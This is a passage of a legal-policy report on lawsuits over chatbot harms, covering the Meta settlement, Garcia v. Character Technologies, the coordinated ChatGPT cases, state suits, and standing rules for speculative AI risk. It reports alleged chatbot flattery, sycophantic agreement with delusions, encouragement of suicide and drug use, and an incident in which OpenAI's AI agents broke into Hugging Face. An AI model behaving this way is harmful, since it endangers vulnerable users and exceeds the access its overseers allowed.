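Some child-safety groups think the states accepted too little. Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, praised the overnight block but told Gioino that the settlement should have required Meta to turn off recommendation algorithms by default. Torrez pointed out that the settlement doesn't directly ban romantic or sexual conversations between Meta's chatbots and minors, a ban New Mexico had won in court. The Center for Digital Democracy, another advocacy group, complained that Meta still makes its money by capturing attention.

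The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends privacy and free speech online, thinks the settlement restricts people too much. EFF (2026) objects that adults must also go through age checks and that Meta will treat new users who refuse as teenagers. After two years, Meta may mistake no more than 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, but the settlement sets no limit on mistaking adults for teenagers. Parents who supervise an account can see the username of everyone who messages their child, which could endanger a teenager whose parents are hostile or abusive.

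EFF also fears that attorneys general will use their enforcement power under the settlement to press Meta to hide posts about abortion or sexual health from teenagers. Meta could normally resist on First Amendment grounds, but EFF thinks the company has given up that defense. Calvert reports a related criticism, that the settlement contains rules no legislature could constitutionally have passed. That may be an advantage of suing for advocates who cannot get a bill through Congress, but it also means that officials and a company can agree on rules for millions of people who had no part in the negotiations.

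Calvert also lists the criticism that the settlement is "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that Meta helped write rules that could burden its competitors. This is plausible for age checks, because Meta had already lobbied to make Apple and Google responsible for them. It is less plausible for the two-hour limit, which Meta must apply to its own users even if TikTok and YouTube never adopt one.

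## The record so far in chatbot-harm suits

Matthew Bergman's firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, began using its design arguments against AI chatbots well before Meta lost its first trial. In October 2024 the firm and Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy organization, filed what they call the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. Dozens of people and several states have since sued over deaths, delusions and violence. The suits have produced one influential ruling and several settlements, but apparently no jury verdict yet.

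### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, used Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. A chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones* told him it loved him and asked him to stay faithful to it. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked. Her claims included strict liability for a defective design and missing warnings, negligence, and deceptive trade practices.

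The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of it continue.

| Issue | What Conway ruled | What she left open |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The company can rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech | Whether the First Amendment protects any of the output |
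| Product | The app is a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas or expression in it | Whether the design was defective |
| Duty | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control | Whether the company took reasonable care |
| Google | Garcia alleged enough to sue it as a component maker and for aiding the app's maker | Whether it supplied a component or knew of a defect |
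| Founders | Garcia could gather evidence on whether a Florida court had power over them | Whether it did |

She dismissed only Garcia's claim for emotional distress, because the alleged misconduct was directed at Sewell and not at his mother.

Rinkerman (2026) points out in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* that Conway had to assume the allegations were true, so she made no finding about what the app did or why Sewell died. This assumption mattered a great deal for Google because Garcia alleged that its own researchers had warned that people might read too much into what such a model wrote, and Conway thought this could show that Google knew the product was defective. Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway could not consider evidence of what Google had since done about the problem.

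No appeals court reviewed the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a company that loses a motion to dismiss in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal, and in July 2025 Conway refused to allow an early one. On January 7, 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. They did not disclose any payment. According to one account that Rinkerman quotes, the companies also committed to new safety features for users under 18.

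Other judges may find Conway's opinion persuasive, but none has to follow it. As Galanter's theory would predict, the companies settled before an appeals court could make it binding, though they also gave up the chance to have it overturned.

### Raine and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They allege that the chatbot drew him "deeper into a dark and hopeless place" when a person might have urged him to get help (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. If that is right,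 it helps the Raines show that a safer design was available.

Seven more suits followed on November 6, 2025. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", as Fortune (2025) reported. A sycophantic model tends to agree with users and flatter them. The lawyers then petitioned for one judge to handle all eight cases. In the petition, they blame the same features in each case: a memory that stores personal details, humanlike mannerisms, constant agreement, and replies that keep the conversation going. Five of the eight cases concern deaths, and the other three were brought by adults who say ChatGPT made them delusional. Only two of the eight users were minors.

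San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted the petition in February and coordinated 12 cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, California's equivalent of a federal multidistrict litigation. OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son, opposed it. The order paused every case until a new judge took over, which delayed the Raines even though they had sued first.

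The new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that he had 33 cases by December 1. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so product liability law does not apply. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, it also said that Adam had been suicidal for years and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

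### What the complaints can show

A complaint is one side's account, written to persuade. Its quotations from chat logs are probably accurate, because the company has the logs and could easily expose a misquotation, but the lawyers choose which passages to quote. The Raines' complaint and OpenAI's answer describe the same conversations, and a reader needs the whole log to judge how often ChatGPT encouraged Adam and how often it tried to help. Claims about what happened inside OpenAI, such as the claim that it rushed its safety tests, are less certain until discovery produces documents or testimony.

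The number of complaints is also a poor measure of how often chatbots cause deaths. According to JURIST, OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide with it each week. At roughly the worldwide suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 72,000 of those 800 million users would die by suicide annually even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many would have used it shortly before they died. Some people may also be alive because a chatbot persuaded them to call a friend, and they have no reason to sue. So the complaints can show that a chatbot wrote alarming things to particular people, but not whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides.

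### Product or service

Whether ChatGPT is a product matters because strict liability applies only to products. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian doubts that courts will extend strict liability to chatbots, since courts have usually treated software as a service. But the main California case cited for that treatment is a 1984 dispute over taxing software on punch cards, which may not carry much weight in an injury suit.

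Conway asked what had caused the harm. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and one had rejected a mother's product liability claim that a video game inspired an attack on her son. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit by a man who claimed it had distracted the driver who hit him. Conway thought Garcia's complaints about missing age checks and humanlike mannerisms resembled the Lyft case. A claim based only on what the chatbot said about suicide would be closer to the video game case.

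This distinction is hard to apply to chatbots. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbors are spying on him, and it agrees. The reply expresses an idea, but the company may have trained the model to be agreeable because that keeps people talking. If he sues, his lawyers will present the case as a challenge to the training, but the company will argue that it targets the reply itself.

If OpenAI wins this argument, the families can probably still sue for negligence, as social media users did in Los Angeles. But they would lose an easier way to prove their case, the consumer-expectations test for design defects, which California and some other states allow. It might also be harder to hold suppliers responsible, because Google could be liable as a component maker only if the finished app was a product.

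Law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, opposes strict liability for AI because courts see the injuries but not the benefits, and so may discourage systems that do more good than harm. This concern is fair for a general-purpose chatbot, but it is weaker against a claim that the company should have checked a user's age, since age checks would preserve most of the benefits to adults.

### Protected speech

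Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred Garcia's whole suit, just as it had defeated suits over music, films and video games. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the suit would restrict the public's right to receive protected speech. Section 230 is a less obvious defense than it was for social media, because the company's own model writes the replies.

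Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech. But she thought it had failed to explain why "words strung together" by a language model are speech. The makers of a video game use its plot and dialogue to communicate ideas. In a 2024 Supreme Court case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether a platform also communicates ideas when it lets an AI model decide which posts to remove, since no person may have chosen the message. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like Barrett's example than a video game.

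FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory, and the criticism has some merit. A reader's right to receive information does not obviously depend on whether a person wrote each sentence. If no chatbot output were speech, a state could forbid chatbots to discuss abortion or criticize its governor without satisfying the First Amendment. But an appeals court could protect most of what chatbots write and still let families sue over misleading safety claims, which get little protection, and over design choices such as a missing parental control, which is not obviously speech.

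### Harm to people who never used the chatbot

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court over his death.

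OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the Soelberg case because much of it overlapped with the state case. Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He reasoned that the two cases could end differently, because OpenAI might have known of a risk to users without knowing of a risk to the people around them. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable for either death.

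Two groups of suits concern mass shootings. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI over the death of her husband, Tiru Chabba, in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the accused gunman's delusions and helped him plan the shooting. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the accused gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

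That defense may be harder to use in seven suits over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families claim that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026).

People generally have no legal duty to stop someone else from committing a crime, but courts make exceptions. Since 1976, California has required psychotherapists to take reasonable care to protect a person a patient seriously threatens. Adams's estate could compare ChatGPT to a therapist who knew she was in danger. This comparison is weaker for the shootings if the gunmen never named their victims. The comparison also assumes that a company "knows" whatever its users type, even if no employee has read it.

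A duty to notice every threat would be expensive. If reviewers spent ten minutes a week on each of the 1.2 million people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT, OpenAI would need 5,000 full-time staff for that group alone. It would also read many private conversations and report some harmless people to the police. A duty that covered only accounts a company had already flagged would cost far less, but it could give companies a reason to flag fewer.

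In one case, a court acted before a threatened attack took place. On April 8, 2026, OpenAI suspended the account of the alleged stalker described earlier, and the woman he had allegedly threatened sued the next day. The judge ordered that the account stay blocked, Bloomberg Government reported. Few potential victims could get such an order, because they would have to know who was planning to hurt them and that the person was using a chatbot.

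### Causation when the user was ill or chose to act

Many of the users in these suits were already unwell. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his existing delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. His illness does not defeat the claim, because California applies the same "substantial factor" test as in the K.G.M. case, but it may reduce what he can recover. As in *Larsen*, OpenAI could argue that it owes damages only for the harm it added, though that harm is much harder to separate out with a delusion than with a car crash.

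The user's own decision is another obstacle. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the link between someone's earlier carelessness and the death. Hospitals and others with custody of the person are one exception. Garcia conceded that Character Technologies had no physical custody of Sewell, so Conway relied on the more general rule that someone who creates a foreseeable risk must take care to reduce it. That settled only whether the company owed a duty, and a jury would still have had to decide whether the chatbot caused his death.

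Plaintiffs' lawyers seem to understand the problem of proving causation. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), their complaint over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, stresses that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). Logs can establish details like this exactly, but not what Mathias would have done if he had read the same philosophy in a book.

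Causation is easier to prove when the user was following the chatbot's advice. PPC Land (2026) reported that in May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had recommended drug combinations to him. If the chat log shows that he took what the chatbot recommended, his parents will not have to prove that it changed his state of mind.

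### Who sues and who pays

A few organizations have brought many of the cases. Tech Justice Law, founded by Meetali Jain, had filed about a dozen suits against OpenAI with other lawyers by October 2026, and it filed four more that month. It works most often with Bergman's firm. Edelson, the plaintiffs' firm that represented several states against Meta, acts for the Raines and the alleged stalker's victim. It also acts for Adams's estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Mark Lanier's firm, which won the K.G.M. verdict, joined one of the November 2025 suits.

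These firms presumably work on contingency, and their costs will be high. By the petition's estimate, preparing the first eight cases would require testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Coordination spreads that cost over 33 cases. The cases have also attracted commercial firms such as McKool Smith, Tech Justice Law's partner in two of the October suits.

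Advocacy groups contribute in other ways. In *Policy in Action*, the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology design, says it helped launch the suits against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google, and asks readers to donate. A Yale Law School project is helping to represent Nelson's parents.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is closer to a group concerned with AI risk in general. The Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026) describes it as the first impact-litigation nonprofit dedicated to safe AI development. Its president, Tyler Whitmer, helped write open letters asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission. The letters reportedly helped win major concessions when OpenAI restructured. Whitmer also filed a brief about an early dispute over AI agents, rather than in support of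 a bereaved family or an injured user. A group with no injured client can therefore still have some influence if an official with the power to sue will listen.

### The suits by Florida and eight other states

State officials can also sue without an injured client. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT, and its suit also names Altman. Four of the ten counts allege unfair or deceptive trade practices. The others include negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. Florida wants damages and a court order that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The state's attorney general had already opened a criminal investigation into the Florida State shooting.

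Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and large parts of their complaints. They mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise. As evidence, they cite suicides, violence, dangerous medical advice and the company's failure to keep a promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

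Unlike the families, the states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa also has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. In November, California sued over the same break-in.

A deception claim avoids much of the difficulty in the families' cases. Whether or not ChatGPT counts as a product, a state can often win by showing that the company's statements were misleading, as New Mexico did against Meta. Bringing nine separate cases also gives the states more chances to win and makes it harder for OpenAI to end the litigation with one favorable ruling.

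Even if such a claim succeeds, a company can sometimes fix the misleading statement without fixing the product. If a court found only that OpenAI had exaggerated ChatGPT's safety for teenagers, the company's cheapest response might be a blunter warning. Advocates who want the chatbot itself changed need the states to win their design or nuisance claims, or to negotiate changes as they did with Meta.

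### What the companies changed

Both companies changed their products while the suits were under way. The table lists the main changes and the other pressures on the companies at the time.

| Date | Change | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls | Garcia's suit in October and a Texas suit that week |
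| August 26, 2025 | OpenAI publishes plans to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis | The Raines sue the same day |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | A federal inquiry into seven chatbot companies and a Senate hearing that month |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI says it will ban users under 18 from open-ended chat | More suits, and a Senate bill introduced the day before to ban AI companions for minors |
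| May 7, 2026 | OpenAI starts to offer Trusted Contact, which can alert someone an adult user has chosen if the user may be at risk of self-harm | At least 12 coordinated suits and Florida's criminal investigation |

No court ordered any of these changes, and the companies made most of them before the January 2026 settlement. Fear of future damages, bad publicity and the prospect of new laws may each have played a part, and the timing fits all three. For example, OpenAI's post on the day the Raines sued was clearly connected with their case, but the company may have been responding more to the news coverage than to the legal claim.

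Most of the changes protect minors, although six of the first eight coordinated cases involved adults. A company worried mainly about those suits would have had reason to do as much for adults. Legislators and reporters, by contrast, have focused on children. This suggests that political and public pressure drove the changes more than the suits did, but the evidence is not decisive because juries also sympathize with children.

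The suits also created some of that pressure. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, Garcia (2025) submitted her complaint and the company's motion to dismiss as exhibits to her testimony. The motion gave senators a formal statement of the company's position that the Constitution protected it from her claims, which a bereaved parent's account alone could not have provided. Without the suit, Garcia could still have testified and reporters could still have told her story, but the company would not have had to answer her in public. Litigation therefore probably sped up the changes, even if the threat of damages was not the main reason for them.

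There is little evidence yet on whether the changes work. Parental controls help only if a parent turns them on. OpenAI had offered them for almost seven months when Mathias Habib died, but his father told reporters that the family had never thought of ChatGPT as dangerous.

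## Court rulings on harms that have not yet happened

Megan Garcia, the Raines and the other families who sued AI companies did so after someone had died. Many AI safety advocates worry more about disasters that have not happened, such as a developer losing control of an AI system. A lawsuit filed after such a disaster may come too late. But plaintiffs can generally recover damages in tort only for injuries, and federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have standing, so a risk alone rarely supports a suit.

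### Why tort law waits for an injury

The scooter with the cheaper brake controller illustrates the tradeoff in making riders wait for an injury before they can sue. The company expects 12 crashes among 100,000 scooters, each causing $500,000 of harm, so every rider bears an expected loss of $60. If all the riders could sue for $60 when they bought their scooters, the company would owe $6 million, the same amount as if it paid the 12 victims in full. It would have the same reason to fit a better brake, and it would have to pay before anyone was hurt. But the courts would have to handle 100,000 claims instead of 12, and each rider who later crashed would have received only $60.

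The U.S. Supreme Court considered a stronger version of this claim in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley, a pipefitter, had spent about three years removing insulation from pipes in the tunnels around Grand Central Terminal in New York. The work covered him in asbestos dust, but he was still healthy. His experts estimated that the exposure had raised his risk of dying of cancer by 1 to 5 percentage points. He sued the railroad for his distress and for the cost of extra medical checkups, about $950 a year.

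The Court rejected the claim for distress because Buckley had no symptoms of disease. It also refused to award him a lump sum for checkups, though it left room for narrower remedies, such as a fund that pays for checkups as people have them. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that tens of millions of people may have had contact with some dangerous substance, and that paying all of them could leave less for those who become ill. The Johns-Manville trust soon ran short of money for asbestos victims, which suggests that his concern was justified.

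*Buckley* interpreted a federal statute on railroad workers, so states can be more generous to plaintiffs. West Virginia's highest court decided in 1999 that healthy people could sue for the cost of medical monitoring, and DuPont's 2004 settlement with people who had drunk contaminated water in the state included monitoring. Monitoring makes sense for a disease that doctors can catch early, but a person who fears an AI disaster has no comparable checkup to ask for.

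### Lujan, Clapper and TransUnion

A plaintiff in federal court must also have standing, whatever law the suit relies on. The Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court drew three requirements from those words. The plaintiff must have an injury that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused it, and a court order must be likely to remedy it.

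Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, challenged a federal rule that exempted American-funded projects abroad from a duty to protect endangered species. Two of its members had visited the habitats of crocodiles in Egypt and of elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka. They said they hoped to return but had no definite plans. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that "some day" intentions did not show an imminent injury. The statute let any person sue, but the Court held that Congress cannot give everyone standing simply by passing such a law.

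*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) made the test for future harm stricter. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They thought the government would intercept their calls to clients and sources, and some had begun flying overseas to talk in person. The Court ruled 5–4 that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs' fear depended on a chain of five events, including that officials would target their contacts, that they would use this law to do so and that a special court would approve. If each of the five events had an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five would be only 33 percent.

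The Court also said that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid an overly speculative harm. A more lenient footnote acknowledged that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm. Later rulings treat that as an alternative to "certainly impending" harm, but no one has said how large a substantial risk must be.

A few months after *Clapper*, documents that Edward Snowden leaked revealed much more about the surveillance. The plaintiffs could not have obtained those documents through discovery, because the Court had ended their case for lack of standing. An AI safety group could face the same problem. The best evidence that a disaster is likely may be in a company's files, but the group cannot demand those files until it has shown that the risk to its members is serious enough.

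In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent credit reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only these 1,853 had standing to seek damages for the false flags. The other 6,332 had faced a risk that a lender would see the error, but none had. The Court said that people facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm can seek an injunction, but that they cannot seek damages in federal court for the risk alone.

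The same requirement has already ended a case about AI. Two news organizations alleged that OpenAI had removed copyright information from their articles before using them to train its models. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024) reports that a federal judge dismissed their claims for damages and an injunction because the organizations lacked standing to seek either.

### When a raised risk was enough

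Federal courts have sometimes accepted a risk as an injury, as they did for members of Friends of the Earth who were afraid to swim in the river below Laidlaw's incinerator. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., relied more directly on statistics. The EPA had let growers keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) argued that this broke an international treaty.

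The rule gave each person a lifetime risk of about 1 in 200,000 of developing nonfatal skin cancer. That is negligible for one person, but NRDC had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would get cancer because of the rule. They held that this was enough for standing. They had first ruled that the risk was too small, but reversed themselves when NRDC asked them to reconsider. NRDC still lost, because the judges decided that the treaty decisions it relied on were not law that an American court could enforce.

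The reasoning favors large groups, because with enough members, even a small risk is nearly certain to injure someone. The same court soon grew uneasy about this in a 2007 case that Public Citizen brought over a federal rule on tire-pressure monitors. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, wrote that almost any regulation slightly changes someone's risk. The court required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after the increase, and it later dismissed that part of the case.

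In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a case about a global risk, Massachusetts and other plaintiffs challenged the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court found, by five votes to four, that Massachusetts had standing because rising seas had already begun to cover land the state owned. Regulating American cars would not stop climate change, but the majority thought slowing it somewhat was enough. It justified its leniency on the grounds that states deserve special consideration when they sue to protect their territory, and that Congress had expressly allowed people to challenge this kind of EPA decision.

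These rulings are harder to apply to an AI catastrophe, because forecasts of one rest mainly on judgment and informed people's estimates differ enormously. NRDC could calculate its risk from measured relationships between ozone, sunlight and cancer. A person who believes there is a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe sees a risk 2,000 times as large as the one in *NRDC*, and of a far worse harm, but a judge who accepted a plaintiff's own estimate would have to let almost anyone sue over almost anything.

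### Modified bacteria in a potato field

In the early 1980s, two University of California scientists wanted to spray potato plants with genetically modified bacteria. The ordinary bacteria carry a protein that helps ice form on leaves. The scientists had deleted the gene for this protein and hoped the altered strain would displace the ordinary one and protect crops from frost. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency that had drawn up rules for genetic engineering, approved the test in 1983. It would have been one of the first deliberate releases of a genetically modified organism.

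The Foundation on Economic Trends, a small group run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued that year with other plaintiffs. They feared that the bacteria might spread and upset natural processes, perhaps even rainfall. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove that any of this would happen. Quimbee's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* explains that the agency's initial assessment can be concise but must examine the possible consequences.

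A trial judge blocked the experiment in May 1984, shortly before it was due to begin. The appeals court upheld that order on February 27, 1985, because NIH had not adequately assessed whether the release needed a full environmental impact statement, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*. NIH had devoted little more than a sentence to the danger that the bacteria would spread, saying that few would travel and that those few would probably not survive. The judges did not decide whether that prediction was wrong. They lifted the trial judge's broader ban on NIH's approval of other releases.

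NIH could comply by writing a better assessment, so the suit could delay the experiment but not prohibit it. Local opposition and further reviews added to the delay, and the scientists planted treated potatoes in April 1987, about three years late. Monitoring found no sign of the harm that Rifkin's side had feared. The ruling delayed the scientists without preventing any known injury, but it also forced officials to consider the risk before the release. If the danger had been real, three years might have been enough time to find it.

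Lawsuits under the National Environmental Policy Act are a weaker tool today. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway line in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies on how detailed their environmental studies should be. The act also applies only when a federal agency makes a decision. A company generally needs no federal permit to train an AI model, so advocates often have no decision to challenge.

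### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer living in Hawaii, and Luis Sancho, a writer in Spain, sued the U.S. Department of Energy and others under the same act over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They argued that it might create a tiny black hole that would grow until it swallowed the Earth, or a strange form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. They asked the court to stop American participation until the government had studied the danger.

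A federal judge in Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* in 2008 without deciding whether the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth, as the plaintiffs feared. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost of building the collider and did not control how it operated, so the judge found no major federal action that required an environmental review. In 2010, months after the collider began producing high-energy collisions, an appeals court agreed that the case could not proceed. It held that the plaintiffs' fear was speculative and that the lack of an American environmental report could not cause the Earth's destruction.

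In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), law professor Eric Johnson argued that courts had no sensible way to handle the dispute over the collider, though he did not claim that the collider was dangerous. A judge cannot check the physics, and nearly every expert who can has a professional interest in the experiment. The usual test for an injunction also fails when the possible loss is the whole world. If judges multiply that loss by any probability above zero, a frightening enough story could persuade them to block anything. Ignoring small probabilities would leave them unable to block even a reckless experiment.

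Johnson suggested that judges examine how reliable the safety argument is instead of trying to settle the science. They could ask whether its authors have conflicts of interest, whether the institution discourages dissent and how often the reasons given for safety have changed. Physicists, for example, first said the collider lacked the energy to make black holes, then that any black holes would evaporate, and later that dense stars would not have survived if such black holes were dangerous.

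A calculation shows why the reliability of the argument matters. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If one such report in 10,000 contains a fatal error, and the true chance in those cases is one in 1,000, the possibility of error adds a risk of one in 10 million, which is 100 times the figure in the report.

The approach suits AI companies fairly well, because a judge who doesn't understand how a company's models work could still see whether it had ignored its own safety staff. The judge would still have to decide how much doubt justifies stopping a project, and no court seems to have adopted the approach. The collider has caused no disaster, and the physicists' argument from stars and cosmic rays was strong, so the courts reached a sensible result. But the courts' reasons would have applied equally to a well-founded fear.

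### Tam Hunt's suit against OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in the same federal court in May 2025, representing himself. He alleged public nuisance, defective and negligent design, and failure to warn. He also made a claim under Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which requires the state to protect natural resources. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he explains that before suing he had spent two years working with state legislators on bills to create an Office of AI Safety and require precautions before harm occurs, but the bills failed early.

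Hunt wanted OpenAI to stop offering its products in Hawaii until it had adequate safety measures. He described this as a pause and said the company only had to do what it had already promised, such as devoting 20 percent of its computing power to safety research. OpenAI replied that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

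The US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* for lack of standing on September 17, 2025. The order italicizes the verbs in the harms Hunt listed, such as that jobs "could" face disruption and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. The judge found that none of these harms met the *Clapper* requirement of being certainly impending. Hunt had also not shown that the risks affected him differently from other residents, and his expertise in AI safety did not count as a personal stake. The order quotes a California judge who told the plaintiffs in an earlier AI case that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

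The judge also saw a problem with the remedy, because an order against OpenAI would leave other companies free to offer similar systems in Hawaii. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, where a partial remedy had been enough. The judge answered that Congress had given Massachusetts a procedural right to challenge the EPA but had given Hunt no similar right.

Part of this reasoning is open to criticism. The majority in *Massachusetts* said that a harm is still an injury when many people share it. If an AI system were about to shut down Hawaii's only power grid, every resident would face much the same danger, and it would be odd if none of them could sue. But Hunt would have lost even without this part of the reasoning, because he had not described any harm that was about to happen to anyone.

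The judge let the Hawaii man suing OpenAI revise every claim except the one about the public trust. The man filed a new complaint in October 2025 and again asked for an immediate order, which OpenAI opposed on the same grounds as before, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). There is no sign that he obtained the order.

Better-funded plaintiffs must also show that they have standing. In April 2025, the U.S. government sued Hawaii to stop it from suing oil companies over climate change. Hawaii sued the companies the next day. Hawaii argued that the government lacked standing, and the federal court in Honolulu dismissed the government's case in *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026).

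The table compares the suits over large or unproven dangers.

| Case | Feared harm | Legal duty at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heckler* (1985) | Spread of modified bacteria | A federal agency's duty to study its decision | Court blocked the experiment until a better study |
| *NRDC* (2006) | Skin cancer from ozone loss | The EPA's duty to follow a treaty | Standing, but NRDC lost |
| *Massachusetts* (2007) | Rising seas | The EPA's duty to apply the Clean Air Act | Massachusetts won |
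| *Sancho* (2008) | Destruction of the Earth | A federal agency's duty to study the collider | Dismissed |
| *Hunt* (2025) | Lost jobs, misinformation and other effects of AI | A company's duties under state tort law | Dismissed |

The two plaintiffs who won were enforcing a procedural duty on a government agency. They had to show only that the agency had skipped a step or used the wrong reasons, which a judge can check from the record, whereas Hunt needed the judge to predict what AI would do. Scalia's opinion in *Lujan* treats procedural claims more leniently. Someone who lives beside the site of a proposed dam can demand an environmental study even if the study might not stop the dam and construction would take years. *Sancho* was also a procedural claim, but it failed because the agency had too little control over the collider. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and the dangers differed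 in how well scientists understood them. Still, an advocate with a choice should probably look for an official who has failed to do something specific.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

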